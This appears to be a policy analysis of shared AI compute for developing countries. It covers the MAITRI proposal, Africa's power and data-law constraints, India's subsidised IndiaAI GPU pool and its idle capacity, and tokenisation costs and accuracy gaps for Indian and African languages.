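Nigeria ranks first on Gitau's demand index. It has 110 million internet users, and its e-commerce and financial services are doing well. But it scores much lower on readiness to host a computing facility, which requires reliable power and skilled staff. Gitau calls this the Nigerian paradox.

Power is the obvious problem. Ayuk, who heads the industry group African Energy Chamber, writes that Nigeria's 17 data centres together needed about 137 megawatts in 2025, while the national grid is notorious for supplying only about four hours of electricity a day. Operators can run generators the rest of the time, but that makes each GPU-hour more expensive.

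Gitau advises governments to train people, prepare datasets and find strong uses before working out how much compute they need. Gitau, who once worked on digital projects for the African Development Bank, recalled going back three years after the bank had bought computers and finding that nobody had ever switched them on. A country in Nigeria's position could reasonably rent compute abroad while it improves its power supply. MAITRI could help if its members offered compute hours and if distance and data laws allowed it.

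### Distance and data laws

Shaun Seow, who runs the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, told the panel that sharing compute between India and Indonesia would not work. He put the distance at 10,000 kilometres and the delay at 50 to 100 milliseconds. The delay is plausible, because light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Delhi and Jakarta are only about 5,000 kilometres apart, but cables rarely take the shortest route. Seow's conclusion is too strong, because how much the delay matters depends on the computing job.

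A delay of 100 milliseconds can spoil a live voice conversation that already has other delays, and it is a serious problem for controlling a robot. It makes little difference to a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. It also matters little for training, where a researcher sends the data and code to the distant machine, waits hours or days, and downloads the weights, or for batch work such as transcribing an archive of radio broadcasts overnight.

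Delay does matter if someone joins small clusters in several countries into one large machine. During training, the chips have to exchange results constantly, and they would spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. Newer methods let distant sites exchange results less often, but pooling is much simpler when each job stays in one place.

UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) provides practical evidence against Seow's view. It reports that 130 startups across Africa had gained access to GPUs on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. One of them, Crane AI Labs, used it to process Luganda, a Ugandan language. UNDP also describes work on offline voice AI for the 1.2 billion people without reliable connectivity. Developers can train such a system in Europe and then run it on a phone, however far the phone is from the data centre.

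Slow connections are a different problem from delay. At 100 megabits a second, ten terabytes of audio recordings would take more than nine days to upload. Qhala's employees do their heavy work in the morning to avoid this kind of congestion. Developers can also shorten uploads by compressing data, or send hard drives by courier instead.

Data-residency laws, which require organisations to keep certain data inside the country, can stop a transfer altogether. Seow said that Indonesia's requirements explain why companies are building data centres there. Ayuk reports that some African countries have such rules for certain sensitive data. A hospital might be unable to send patient records to a shared machine abroad, but a university could still send public-domain books or satellite images. Many useful projects use data that can be sent abroad, but projects in health and public services, which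 the summit repeatedly named as priorities, often need restricted data.

At another summit session, the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed federated learning, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure*. Each participant receives a copy of a model, trains it on local data and sends back only the changes to the weights. A coordinator combines the changes and sends out an improved copy. Regions could contribute to a common model and keep ownership of their data. But each region needs its own compute for training, so the method is least helpful to those with the fewest chips. The weight changes can also reveal something about the underlying data unless the participants take further precautions.

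Another option is a data embassy, a facility in one country that holds another country's data under the owner's law. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg on this basis. Regional data embassies are among the planned uses of the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which UNDP and partners began to design in February 2026, according to the Embassy of Italy in Kenya's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). The goal is to mobilise up to $10 billion for AI in Africa.

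### Empty data centres

Martin Tisné of Current AI worried that countries would build compute and then not use it. He told the panel that some data centres around the world were already "white elephants" running far below capacity. He thought compute would do little for countries' sovereignty unless they also had data in their own languages and properly funded open-source software.

This is the best-supported of the panel's objections. Tsado and Miller report that many African data-centre operators have under-used racks and slower returns than they expected, even though researchers and startups cannot get enough GPU time. They attribute this to uncertain demand and the high prices small African buyers pay for GPUs, which also take a long time to arrive. An empty rack provides only space, power and cooling, and an operator who cannot count on customers will hesitate to fill it with expensive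 chips. Without the chips, the operator has no affordable GPU time to attract customers.

ThisDay's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026) reported figures from an industry discussion that fit this account. Africa has roughly 0.2% of the world's AI compute and 0.3% of public cloud use. Customers can use cloud services from abroad, so the low share of cloud use suggests that Africa is held back by a lack of money, skills and demand as well as of local machines. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*, participants in the same discussion concluded that large cloud companies expand in Africa where demand is mature. One speaker thought governments could start the process by hosting national identity and financial systems locally.

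Public workloads would give a data centre steady income, but most of them do not need GPUs. A ministry that moves its tax records to a local facility helps pay for the building and power supply, but someone still has to buy the GPUs that AI developers need.

### Who would pay

Seow preferred to combine the demand of many small buyers. Startups and charities would negotiate jointly with cloud companies for a lower price, and philanthropists would subsidise part of it. Tsado and Miller describe African companies such as Udutech that rent out GPU time, and say that emerging services of this kind aim to pool demand and purchasing. They also cite a Tunisian incubator that shared one Nvidia AI system among eight startups, which then attracted new capital.

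Pooling demand avoids the cost of building anything. But suppliers give discounts for guaranteed purchases, so someone has to pay for hours that members reserve and do not use. Africa's bargaining power may also be modest, because an order for 285 chips' worth of time is small next to the 12,000 GPUs that the African company Cassava Technologies plans to deploy with Nvidia. Buyers would get better terms if they added government and commercial work to the order.

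Donated GPU-hours can arrive faster. The 1.5 million in the Italian programme came through Cineca, the consortium that operates Leonardo, and the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which UNDP and the Italian government lead. That is twelve times what Gitau believes Africa has in a year. The hours went to 130 innovators, an average of about 11,500 each, which is equivalent to running one GPU continuously for sixteen months.

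The donors also set the terms. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) describes a six-month programme with 20 places for ventures with immediate computing needs and 100 for early-stage ventures with "limited readiness". Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme opens for African AI innovators* lists 14 eligible countries, which do not include Nigeria, first on Gitau's demand index. The organisers may have widened the list since, because the Embassy of Italy in Kenya's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) counts 18 countries in June 2026. It also records all 1.5 million hours as "deployed", so a startup that built its product on them now needs another source.

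Tsado and Lee also have reservations about credits for American cloud services. African researchers seldom get the newest chips and often wait until users elsewhere have finished. Leading teams use up their credits within months, and local engineers do not learn to install and manage a cluster. Tsado and Lee calculate that $1 million in credits would give ten startups five hours a day on an A100 for two years. The same money spent on GPUs in Africa would support fifteen startups for ten hours a day for at least five years.

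By that comparison, local ownership yields seven and a half times as many hours. It would still provide more hours if the startups used only about a seventh of the planned time, which is a partial answer to Tisné. But the result depends on the cloud price. Tsado and Lee's figure of $5,000 a month for five hours a day is about $33 an hour, which is nearer the price of a server with eight A100s than of a single chip. Their local option costs about $3.65 an hour. Anyone who can rent an A100 for less than that would get more hours from credits, and the price in India's pool is well under a dollar. Tsado also co-founded Alliance4ai, which works on reducing the risks of the local option.

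Shared regional hubs suit countries that want lasting capacity and local expertise. The World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025) suggests jointly funded regional data centres, cooperatives and shared renewable power. The Government of India favoured shared hubs partly because, as the issue note in its *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025) argued, spreading compute out could reduce the concentration of carbon emissions in existing clusters.

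Leonardo is a good example of a shared hub because the EU and a group of European countries paid for it together and Italy hosts it. Europe had common institutions and a common budget to draw on. African plans are at an earlier stage. University of Cape Town's *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* describes a workshop whose participants wanted a system that was quick to deploy and productive from the start, and took the university's own cluster as a reference point. Manifund's *Towards shared AI compute infrastructure* presents a research team's plan to draft a policy framework for regional, jointly financed compute.

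The members of a hub have to agree on who hosts it, how to divide the hours and what happens if one of them stops paying. They all depend on the host's courts and power grid, and advanced American chips may need an export licence. Tsado and Lee suggest starting with $15 million of GPUs spread across several African regions, enough for around 100 startups or research teams. That seems a more sensible first step than a very large campus. The loss would be bearable if demand didn't appear, and using several sites would reduce dependence on any one government.

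According to the session's moderator, Andrew Sweet of the Rockefeller Foundation, Gitau has also argued that technology companies wanting African data should provide compute in return. This gives poorer countries something to bargain with. But the company could keep its copy of the data forever, while the GPU-hours would run out, so a fair contract would have to limit how the company uses the data or give the country a continuing return.

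### The ITU pilot and the position in December 2026

India is also taking part in a related international project, the AI for Good Lab. On 9 October 2026 its communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, opened an AI for Good Lab workshop, which India's Department of Telecommunications organised with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. IANS reports that India is one of ten pilot countries, alongside partners from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. India is to offer its experience with shared compute, open datasets and digital public infrastructure, and to lead technical cooperation among the pilot countries.

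The participants worked on a plan for involving institutions, choosing priority sectors and sharing knowledge, and reached a common understanding of what an AI sandbox would require. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which developers can test whether a system is fair, robust and safe before they offer it to the public. Scindia said that India was adding 20,000 GPUs to its pool, but the report mentions no offer of GPU time to the other nine countries. The pilot therefore overlaps with MAITRI's capability, collaboration and compliance pillars but does little for compute, although IANS does not mention MAITRI.

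In the interview that Singh and Garg published in May 2026, Garg said that the real work on MAITRI was only beginning. There is no public evidence that MAITRI had a member list, a working portal or any GPU-hours to lend by December. The 1.5 million hours that African startups received in 2026 came through the Italian programme, which had opened for applications months before the Delhi summit.

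## India's subsidised GPU pool as a model for others

While MAITRI was still a proposal, India already had a working domestic scheme to show other governments. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies supply AI chips, the state pays part of the hourly rent, and approved users book time through the IndiaAI Compute Portal. *Democratising AI in India* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), a government document published shortly before the summit, presented AI as following the same path as Aadhaar and UPI.

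The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, about $1.3 billion at the time (a crore is ten million). About ₹4,568 crore (44%) was for compute (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The first goal was at least 10,000 GPUs. In March 2026 a minister told parliament that the pool had 38,231 (IANS, 2026).

### How companies supply the chips

IndiaAI, the IT ministry division that runs the mission, relies on private companies for most of the chips it counts. It invites them to bid an hourly price for each type of chip and length of rental. The winners buy the chips, install them in their own data centres and rent them to users IndiaAI approves. Ten companies won places in the first round, with 18,693 GPUs between them, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). More than two-thirds were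 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used to train large models. The suppliers include Reliance's Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, and Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists data centres in six cities.

The government calls these chips "onboarded", but they are not necessarily running. In July 2025 it reported 34,381 onboarded GPUs, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. Around the same time, Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reported that little more than half that number had been installed from the first two rounds. First-round suppliers had six months to install their machines, but Jio and CtrlS Datacenters had not yet done so as the August deadline approached.

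Bidding also lowers prices only where companies compete. In the price list in Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), the lowest bid for eight Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each was ₹1,087 an hour. The lowest bid for eight A100s with half the memory was ₹3,176, from a different company, presumably because few rivals bid for the lesser chip.

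### Who can apply

The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) describes the rules for getting access to the subsidised GPUs. Startups need official recognition and experience with AI. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or a similar record. Small businesses and government bodies can also apply. Applicants register, upload proof of their status and submit a detailed proposal. Requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours (eight GPUs running for 26 days) get automatic approval in monthly batches, and a committee reviews anything larger.

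Some vetting is unavoidable when the state pays part of the bill, but it takes time and favours applicants used to paperwork. Omprakash Subbarao, head of the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, made this point in Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026). He would give researchers in multilingual AI and safety a basic allowance of GPU time with very little paperwork, and give startups more once they had shown results.

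In the same article, Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, complained about a seven-day cap on leases. A startup whose training run needs ten days would have to renew partway through, when the chips might no longer be available. The cap can't apply to everyone, because the official price list includes rentals of up to a year and the scheme's largest user had chips for six months.

### One user's bill

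Suppose a startup in Pune wants to adapt an existing model to answer farmers' questions in Marathi and needs eight H100s for 25 days. That is 4,800 GPU-hours, just under the limit for automatic approval. The lowest on-demand bid for an H100 was ₹153 an hour, and the state pays up to 40% of the cost.

| | Price per GPU-hour | Bill for 4,800 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Global average implied by official figures | about ₹200 | about ₹960,000 |
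| Lowest Indian bid, without subsidy | ₹153 | ₹734,400 |
| Lowest Indian bid, with 40% subsidy | ₹91.80 | ₹440,640 |

The subsidy saves the startup ₹293,760, so it pays about $5,000 instead of $8,000. Cheap bids save it perhaps another ₹225,000 compared with renting abroad, at no cost to the government, though this estimate is rough because the global average covers many kinds of chip.

Kate put the subsidy at 40–60% of the cost. Forty percent fits the other evidence better, because it would cut the ₹153 bid to about ₹92, the H100 price that the IT minister quoted in parliament, according to The Morung Express.

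The ₹65 an hour that officials usually advertise is an average across all chip types. An Nvidia L4, a small chip better suited to running models than training them, cost ₹45 before the subsidy, and the much more powerful B200 cost ₹323. Someone who budgets ₹65 for an H100 will be about 30% short.

### Who received the hours

By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects, IANS reported. Government bodies had 78 of them, startups and small businesses 76, and academics, other researchers and students 36. By August it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to a parliamentary reply reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is an average of about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, equivalent to four to five GPUs running continuously for a year.

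Sarvam AI received far more. The government chose it to build a large language model for India and gave it subsidised use of 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. The 9.3 million figure therefore cannot include Sarvam's allocation. In the scheme's first months, Sarvam had 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs that IndiaAI had allocated, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*.

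Sarvam's bill was ₹246.71 crore, of which the state covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, according to press reports collected by the personal website veda.ng. The state provided this support through convertible debentures, which are loans that convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the state could get 1–2% of the company, in a funding round that valued it at $1.5 billion. If that valuation holds, the stake would be worth $15–30 million, more than the subsidy of about $11 million. Sarvam has since launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

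Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India favours this kind of concentration, because scale matters so much in building the most capable models. Subbarao's tiers would spread the GPU hours more widely. The disagreement matters less than it would if the pool were full, because with most of the chips idle, India could have supplied Sarvam and several hundred smaller projects at once.

### Idle chips and the 100,000 target

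Only about a fifth of the GPUs on the portal were in use in March 2026, according to Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026). veda.ng gives the figures from a letter IndiaAI sent to its suppliers, which The Economic Times had obtained: companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418. A month earlier, the Takshashila Institution had put the number in use at 15,114, about twice as many. It may have counted assigned GPUs, which would make its figure roughly consistent with IndiaAI's.

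The Takshashila Institution suspects that bureaucracy is to blame. That could explain why more than 20,000 chips had no user, but not why more than 5,000 sat idle after IndiaAI had assigned them. Telecomlive also mentions slow deployment and users' lack of money. Both are plausible explanations for the idle chips, the second because startups with approval still have to pay 60% of the bill.

The type of demand may also be part of the problem. Kate estimated that training takes about 80% of the GPU-hours consumed, but that more than 60% of the startups asking for access want to run finished models for customers. Those startups need chips every day at a predictable price, and a scheme built around project proposals and short leases doesn't suit them well. Subbarao added that reliability was a problem, citing past failures of AIRAWAT, a separate public AI supercomputer.

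The government has kept raising its targets. At the summit, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that 20,000 more GPUs were on their way and that orders for another 40,000 would follow, according to Telecomlive's *India to more than double its GPU capacity in six months* (2026). Those additions would bring the pool to about 98,000. In July, Outlook Respawn's *India’s GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) reported a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026, but the portal still listed just over 38,000 at the time.

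An opinion article in Rising Kashmir puts the pool at more than 58,000 chips, but that total matches the existing chips plus the promised 20,000, which the communications minister was still describing in October as an addition in progress. The latest bidding round was for 10,000 more. Even if both batches arrived in full by the end of December, the pool would have about 68,000 chips, so India will almost certainly miss the target.

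Missing the expansion target will do little harm while so many chips are idle. The case for expansion rests on future use. Abhishek Singh, a senior IT ministry official, said in March that India could need 200,000 GPUs as millions of people take up AI (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh*). He may be right, but most of that demand would come from running models for the public, and commercial cloud companies could serve much of it without a subsidy.

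### When demand or subsidy falls short

Suppliers bear most of the loss from idle chips, because they bought the hardware and earn rent only when someone uses it. An H100 used continuously for five years at the one-month bid price of ₹134 an hour would bring in over $60,000, but one used 22% of the time would bring in about $14,000. The World Bank puts the price of a single advanced Nvidia chip at $30,000–40,000, before electricity or buildings, so at 22% use a supplier with no other customers would lose money on every chip.

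In October 2026 officials told Business Standard that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell their capacity worldwide at commercial rates, as the suppliers had asked. One official said that there was not enough uptake in India, and that foreign sales would keep the companies profitable until domestic demand grew.

Renting idle GPUs to foreign customers is sensible, since it takes nothing from Indian users if none of them had booked the machines. But officials expect commercial rates to be higher than the bid prices, so a supplier that could choose between Indian and foreign customers would prefer the foreign ones. Unless the contracts reserve capacity for approved Indian users, a startup could find in 2028 that a foreign company had already rented the chips it needed.

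The government has also changed the terms for the new round of 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders in advance and pass it on to users as they apply. This moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the taxpayer. Five years of 10,000 GPUs is 438 million GPU-hours. At ₹115 an hour, the average lowest bid so far, they would cost about ₹5,040 crore, which is more than the mission's whole allocation for compute. Cheaper chips would reduce the sum, and users would repay part of it. If users took every hour and paid 60% of the cost, the state would recover about ₹3,020 crore. If they took a fifth of the hours at the same rate, it would recover about ₹600 crore.

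IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore by February 2026, 3.9% of the mission's total budget, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng. Low use keeps the subsidy bill down. If all 38,000 GPUs were used around the clock, a 40% subsidy on the average bid would cost about ₹1,530 crore a year and use up the compute allocation in three years. With 100,000 GPUs, the allocation would last about fourteen months. India has therefore not yet shown that it can afford the pool it advertises at near full use.

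### The December 2025 white paper

*Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, makes the fullest official argument for treating compute as a shared resource. The office describes the paper's series as explanatory, not formal policy.

Jain proposes that governments treat compute, data and models as digital public goods, or "shared public utilities, rather than proprietary assets". This would mean open data repositories, subsidised compute clouds and open-source model hubs, which people could use without living near the machines. The reason is that computing resources are concentrated. India hosts nearly 20% of the world's data but has only 3% of its data-centre capacity, and a few global companies and big cities have most of the chips.

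The plan starts with software. In the first phase, India would build directories of what is available, common descriptions of datasets, and standard procedures for requesting access. Later it could add ways to use data without moving it, consent systems for personal data, and an exchange that coordinates compute across many providers. A researcher might then make one request and get time on whichever supplier's machines were free, instead of dealing with each company's system. The National AI Research Resource in the United States similarly gives researchers one portal to computing from many institutions.

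Jain rightly warns that a badly designed access system could create new bottlenecks and shut out small institutions, a risk India's own portal illustrates, and that shared standards are hard to maintain across many providers. He wants the approach to complement private investment and does not expect state-owned infrastructure to be enough by itself.

### Does compute behave like Aadhaar or UPI?

Once UPI existed, adding another shopkeeper cost very little. It becomes more useful as more people join, because each of them can pay, and be paid by, all the others. Aadhaar had the large one-off cost of recording the fingerprints and iris scans of over a billion people, but checking an identity afterwards takes very little computing.

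Unlike UPI, a GPU pool needs roughly twice the chips, electricity and subsidy when the number of busy users doubles. Beyond a certain point, each new user makes the queue longer for everyone else. Only the portal, which takes applications and directs users to suppliers, has costs like UPI's.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. He expects its replacement to cost less for the same work, because large companies are already competing to make computing cheaper. He concludes that India is spending public money on the one input whose price would fall anyway, and he would rather see it spent on data in Indian languages.

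He is right that the money buys something that loses its value, but a startup that needs to train a model in 2026 gains nothing from cheap chips in 2030. Under the original terms, the private suppliers also bore the loss in value, since the state paid only for hours that people used. The five-year purchase weakens that defence, because in 2031 the government could still be paying 2026 prices for time on ageing chips.

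A user's results can outlast the chip that produced them. For example, other people could reuse the weights that Sarvam produced with its GPU-hours. To build on this, the Takshashila Institution suggests replacing the portal's quotas with vouchers that users could spend at any cloud company that follows common technical standards, and requiring users to publish the models and datasets they make. India has no such requirement, and the 20 teams it supports to build foundation models keep their intellectual property.

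Vouchers would bring the scheme closer to UPI, where many companies compete under one set of rules, but some of the subsidy would go to Amazon and Microsoft. A publication rule would deter startups whose model is their main asset, so it would be easier to defend if it applied only to large grants, or to universities and government bodies.

### Which countries could afford it

For many middle-income countries, paying for the subsidy would be the easy part of copying India's GPU pool. Kenya's economy is about a thirtieth the size of India's. If Kenya spent the same share of its income on compute as India has budgeted, it would have nearly $4 million a year. At India's prices, that would cover a 40% subsidy on about 7 million GPU-hours, nearly three times Shikoh Gitau's estimate of what all of Africa needs for training and research.

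Kenya would pay more than India, though. Tsado and Lee's figure for GPUs owned and run in Africa was about $3.65 an hour, almost three times the average Indian bid. The same money would support about 2.5 million hours, which is still a lot, but the user's share would be a problem. The Pune startup's 4,800 hours would cost a Nairobi startup over $10,000 after a 40% subsidy, and Indian users already struggle to pay half that. A poorer country would probably have to cover much more than 40% of the bill, at least for universities.

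India also had enough large companies willing to buy chips before they had customers. It has about 1,280 megawatts of cloud data-centre capacity, according to the Press Information Bureau, and its bidders have wealthy parent groups and a home market of 1.4 billion people. South Africa, Egypt, Indonesia and Brazil have data-centre industries that could support a smaller tender. Kenya and Nigeria might attract a few bidders, though unreliable power would raise the price in Nigeria. All six countries would have to pay for chips in dollars. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* acknowledges that these chips come mainly from one country.

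Gujarat's shared GPU service is a smaller version of India's national pool. The state set it up in September 2026 for government departments, public institutions and selected startups, according to ProKerala's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). A state-run company manages the machines and allocates time based on need and feasibility. The service doesn't need a dozen competing suppliers, and government departments provide some of the demand from the start. It may be the more useful model for a small country, if the government starts with a few hundred chips and adds more only when people are using them.

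In most low-income countries, a tender to supply GPUs would attract one bidder or none. Their governments would do better to pay part of the cost of renting chips abroad, and India's suppliers have tens of thousands to spare. But the rent would be at the full commercial rate, because India subsidises only Indian users.

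## Open datasets and language resources

Sahdev thought India was wrong to subsidise chips and would rather it spent the money on data in Indian languages. Such data is needed because AI models make more mistakes in Yoruba or Tamil than in English, and they use more computation to produce the same answer.

The mistakes come mainly from a shortage of training text. Developers take most of their text from the web, which has little in Yoruba even though tens of millions of people speak it. Researchers call such languages low-resource. The extra computation comes from the way models divide text into pieces.

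### Why the same text costs more in Tamil

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces produced by a program called a tokeniser. Developers fix the tokeniser's vocabulary before they train the model, using software that merges frequent letter sequences in a large body of text into single tokens. If most of that text is English, a common word such as "farmer" becomes one token, while the Tamil word for farmer may be split into several. Text in a script that the vocabulary hardly covers can be broken down into individual bytes, the units computers use to store characters.

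AI companies charge by the token, and a model runs once for every token it writes. More tokens therefore mean a higher bill and a longer wait, or more GPU-hours for anyone running the model on their own machines.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compared token counts for 120 short texts from beginners' programming lessons in six languages. The table applies the paper's average ratios to a text that takes 1,000 tokens in English. The cost column assumes that a tutoring service sends a million such texts to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, at $2.50 per million tokens.

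| Language | Tokens, GPT-4o | Cost of a million texts | Tokens, Qwen2.5-7B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | $2,500 | 1,000 |
| Arabic | 1,440 | $3,600 | 1,700 |
| Bengali | 1,560 | $3,900 | 4,500 |
| Hindi | 1,720 | $4,300 | 4,860 |
| Tamil | 2,090 | $5,225 | 6,550 |
| Yoruba | 2,370 | $5,925 | 3,180 |

A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. GPT-4o's limit is 128,000 tokens, which hold as much content as 82,000 English tokens when the text is in Bengali and 54,000 when it is in Yoruba. The start of a long lesson therefore drops out of the model's input sooner in these languages than in English.

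Speakers of Bengali and Hindi checked the translations into those languages. The Arabic, Tamil and Yoruba texts are machine translations that got only a quick inspection, so their ratios are less reliable. Programming lessons make the tokeniser look better than it is, because error names such as "TypeError" stay in English in every language. When Roy and colleagues counted only the longer lessons written mostly in Bengali script, the Bengali ratio rose from 1.50 to 1.79.

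They concluded that commercial developers had invested more in other languages than the developers of open-weight models had. That was fair for the two open-weight models they tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have caught up. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared 11 tokenisers on 19 African languages. The tokenisers of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Llama 4, did better on average than that of OpenAI's GPT-5. The difference was largest for Amharic, which takes about nine tokens per word with OpenAI's tokeniser and three with Gemma 4's. Developers can therefore remove much of the penalty by giving a script enough room in the vocabulary.

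Somide found that the GPT-5 tokeniser used between 1.35 times (Hausa) and 8.9 times (N'Ko, which has its own West African script) as many tokens per word for African languages as for English. Some languages express more in a word than others, so tokens per word is an imperfect guide to how many tokens a whole message needs. "I love you", for example, is one word in Zulu, *ngiyakuthanda*. Somide treats the ratio as a measure of the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning, which overstates the penalty for Zulu and probably for Amharic.

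*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing 997 pairs of whole sentences in each language. Among languages with fewer speakers, those in Latin script need relatively few tokens, while those in other scripts need far more. The worst case was Shan, a language of Myanmar, which took 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The paper also reports that T5, an older Google model, needs only a fifth as many tokens for Chinese as for English. That is almost certainly an artefact, because T5's tokeniser replaces whole stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token, which loses the text.

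*The Token Tax* (2025) makes the stronger claim that doubling the tokens per word quadruples the cost of training. But only the part of the calculation that compares each token with all the others quadruples. For texts of ordinary length, most of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the cost would be closer to double.

### How much worse the answers are

*The Token Tax* also tested ten models in English and 16 African languages. Most scored 25 to 40 percentage points lower in the African languages. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek R1 (15 points) and OpenAI's o1 (23 points), which reason step by step before they answer.

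Scores vary a great deal within Africa. Somide took GPT-4o's published results on three tests, covering general knowledge, logical inference and school mathematics, and set them beside the token counts for 15 languages. Five of them show the pattern:

| Language | Tokens per word (English = 1) | GPT-4o's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74% |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 69% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59% |
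| Lingala | 1.48 | 45% |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 37% |

GPT-4o performed badly in Wolof, which needs few tokens, and passably in Amharic, which needs very many. Somide found no correlation between token count and accuracy across all 15 languages, and suggests that accuracy depends on how much text in a language the developers had for training. Fifteen languages and one model are too few to rule out a modest effect, and *The Token Tax* did find a link between more tokens and lower accuracy, though it was statistically significant in only about half of the tests. The shortage of text still looks like the larger problem for accuracy, and a better tokeniser would do little for Wolof.

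Somide also advises African companies that they can switch to a model with a cheaper tokeniser without expecting worse answers, but the evidence does not support this. Changing the tokeniser means changing the model, and a comparison of languages within GPT-4o cannot predict how well Gemma 4 answers in Amharic.

*BhashaBench V1* (2025), a set of tests on Indian subject matter, found that models generally did better in English than in Hindi in every field it covered, even though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. Scores also varied by subject, with GPT-4o getting 76% of the legal questions right but only 60% of those on Ayurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine.

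The best models of December 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4o, so these scores are probably out of date. But in February, Anthropic acknowledged that AI models still performed better in English than in Indian languages.

### AIKosh, Bhashini and Masakhane

India's main offering is AIKosh, a government platform for datasets and models. In February 2026 it held 7,541 datasets and 273 models from 20 sectors, according to the Press Information Bureau. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads. That is just over three downloads per item, so many of the datasets have probably hardly been used.

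AIKosh also has permission-based access, which lets contributors decide who gets their data. Anyone may download, change and share an open dataset for any purpose without asking. India also has open datasets on another site, data.gov.in, where a government licence has allowed people to reuse non-sensitive public data since 2017. Requiring permission is reasonable for hospital scans or recordings of identifiable people. But it limits what AIKosh could contribute to MAITRI, since an Indian agency that approves a request from a university in Chennai may refuse one from a startup in Nairobi. The total of 7,541 is therefore a poor guide to how many datasets another country could use.

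Bhashini, which the Indian government launched in July 2022, provides translation and speech services so that people can use public websites and apps in their own language. The Press Information Bureau credits it with more than 36 languages, 350 AI models and 450 active customers. Part of its data comes from Bhasha Daan ("language donation"). Volunteers go online to read sentences aloud, type out what they hear, translate text or check other people's contributions. Such recordings are valuable for languages that people speak far more than they write.

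Masakhane is a network of African researchers and language speakers who build datasets and tools for African languages. Its name means "we build together" in Zulu. Unlike Bhashini, it isn't a government service, and much of what it produces is for other researchers. For example, the standard international set of parallel sentences didn't include Nigerian Pidgin, so Somide could measure it only by using a Masakhane collection of translated news. That collection lacked eight of the 22 languages in Somide's study, so much remains to be done even for languages with millions of speakers.

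Many countries can use the same recordings and translated text, for example to adapt an open-weight model to their own languages, whereas each GPU-hour can be used only once. But someone first has to pay to collect the data.

### What thirteen developers promised

The thirteen signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments made their promises on usage data and language testing on 19 February 2026. They include Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group.

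Companies can release the usage statistics directly or through international collaborations, according to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026). IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw expected the statistics to show which skills workers will need. Figures by language would also help a ministry see whether farmers were using a chatbot in Marathi or giving up and switching to Hindi. The commitment on language testing includes developing new tools and benchmarks.

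Neither Kumar nor The Asia Group mentions a list of languages, a minimum score or a penalty. A company could test its model in Wolof, find that it performs poorly and still meet its commitment.

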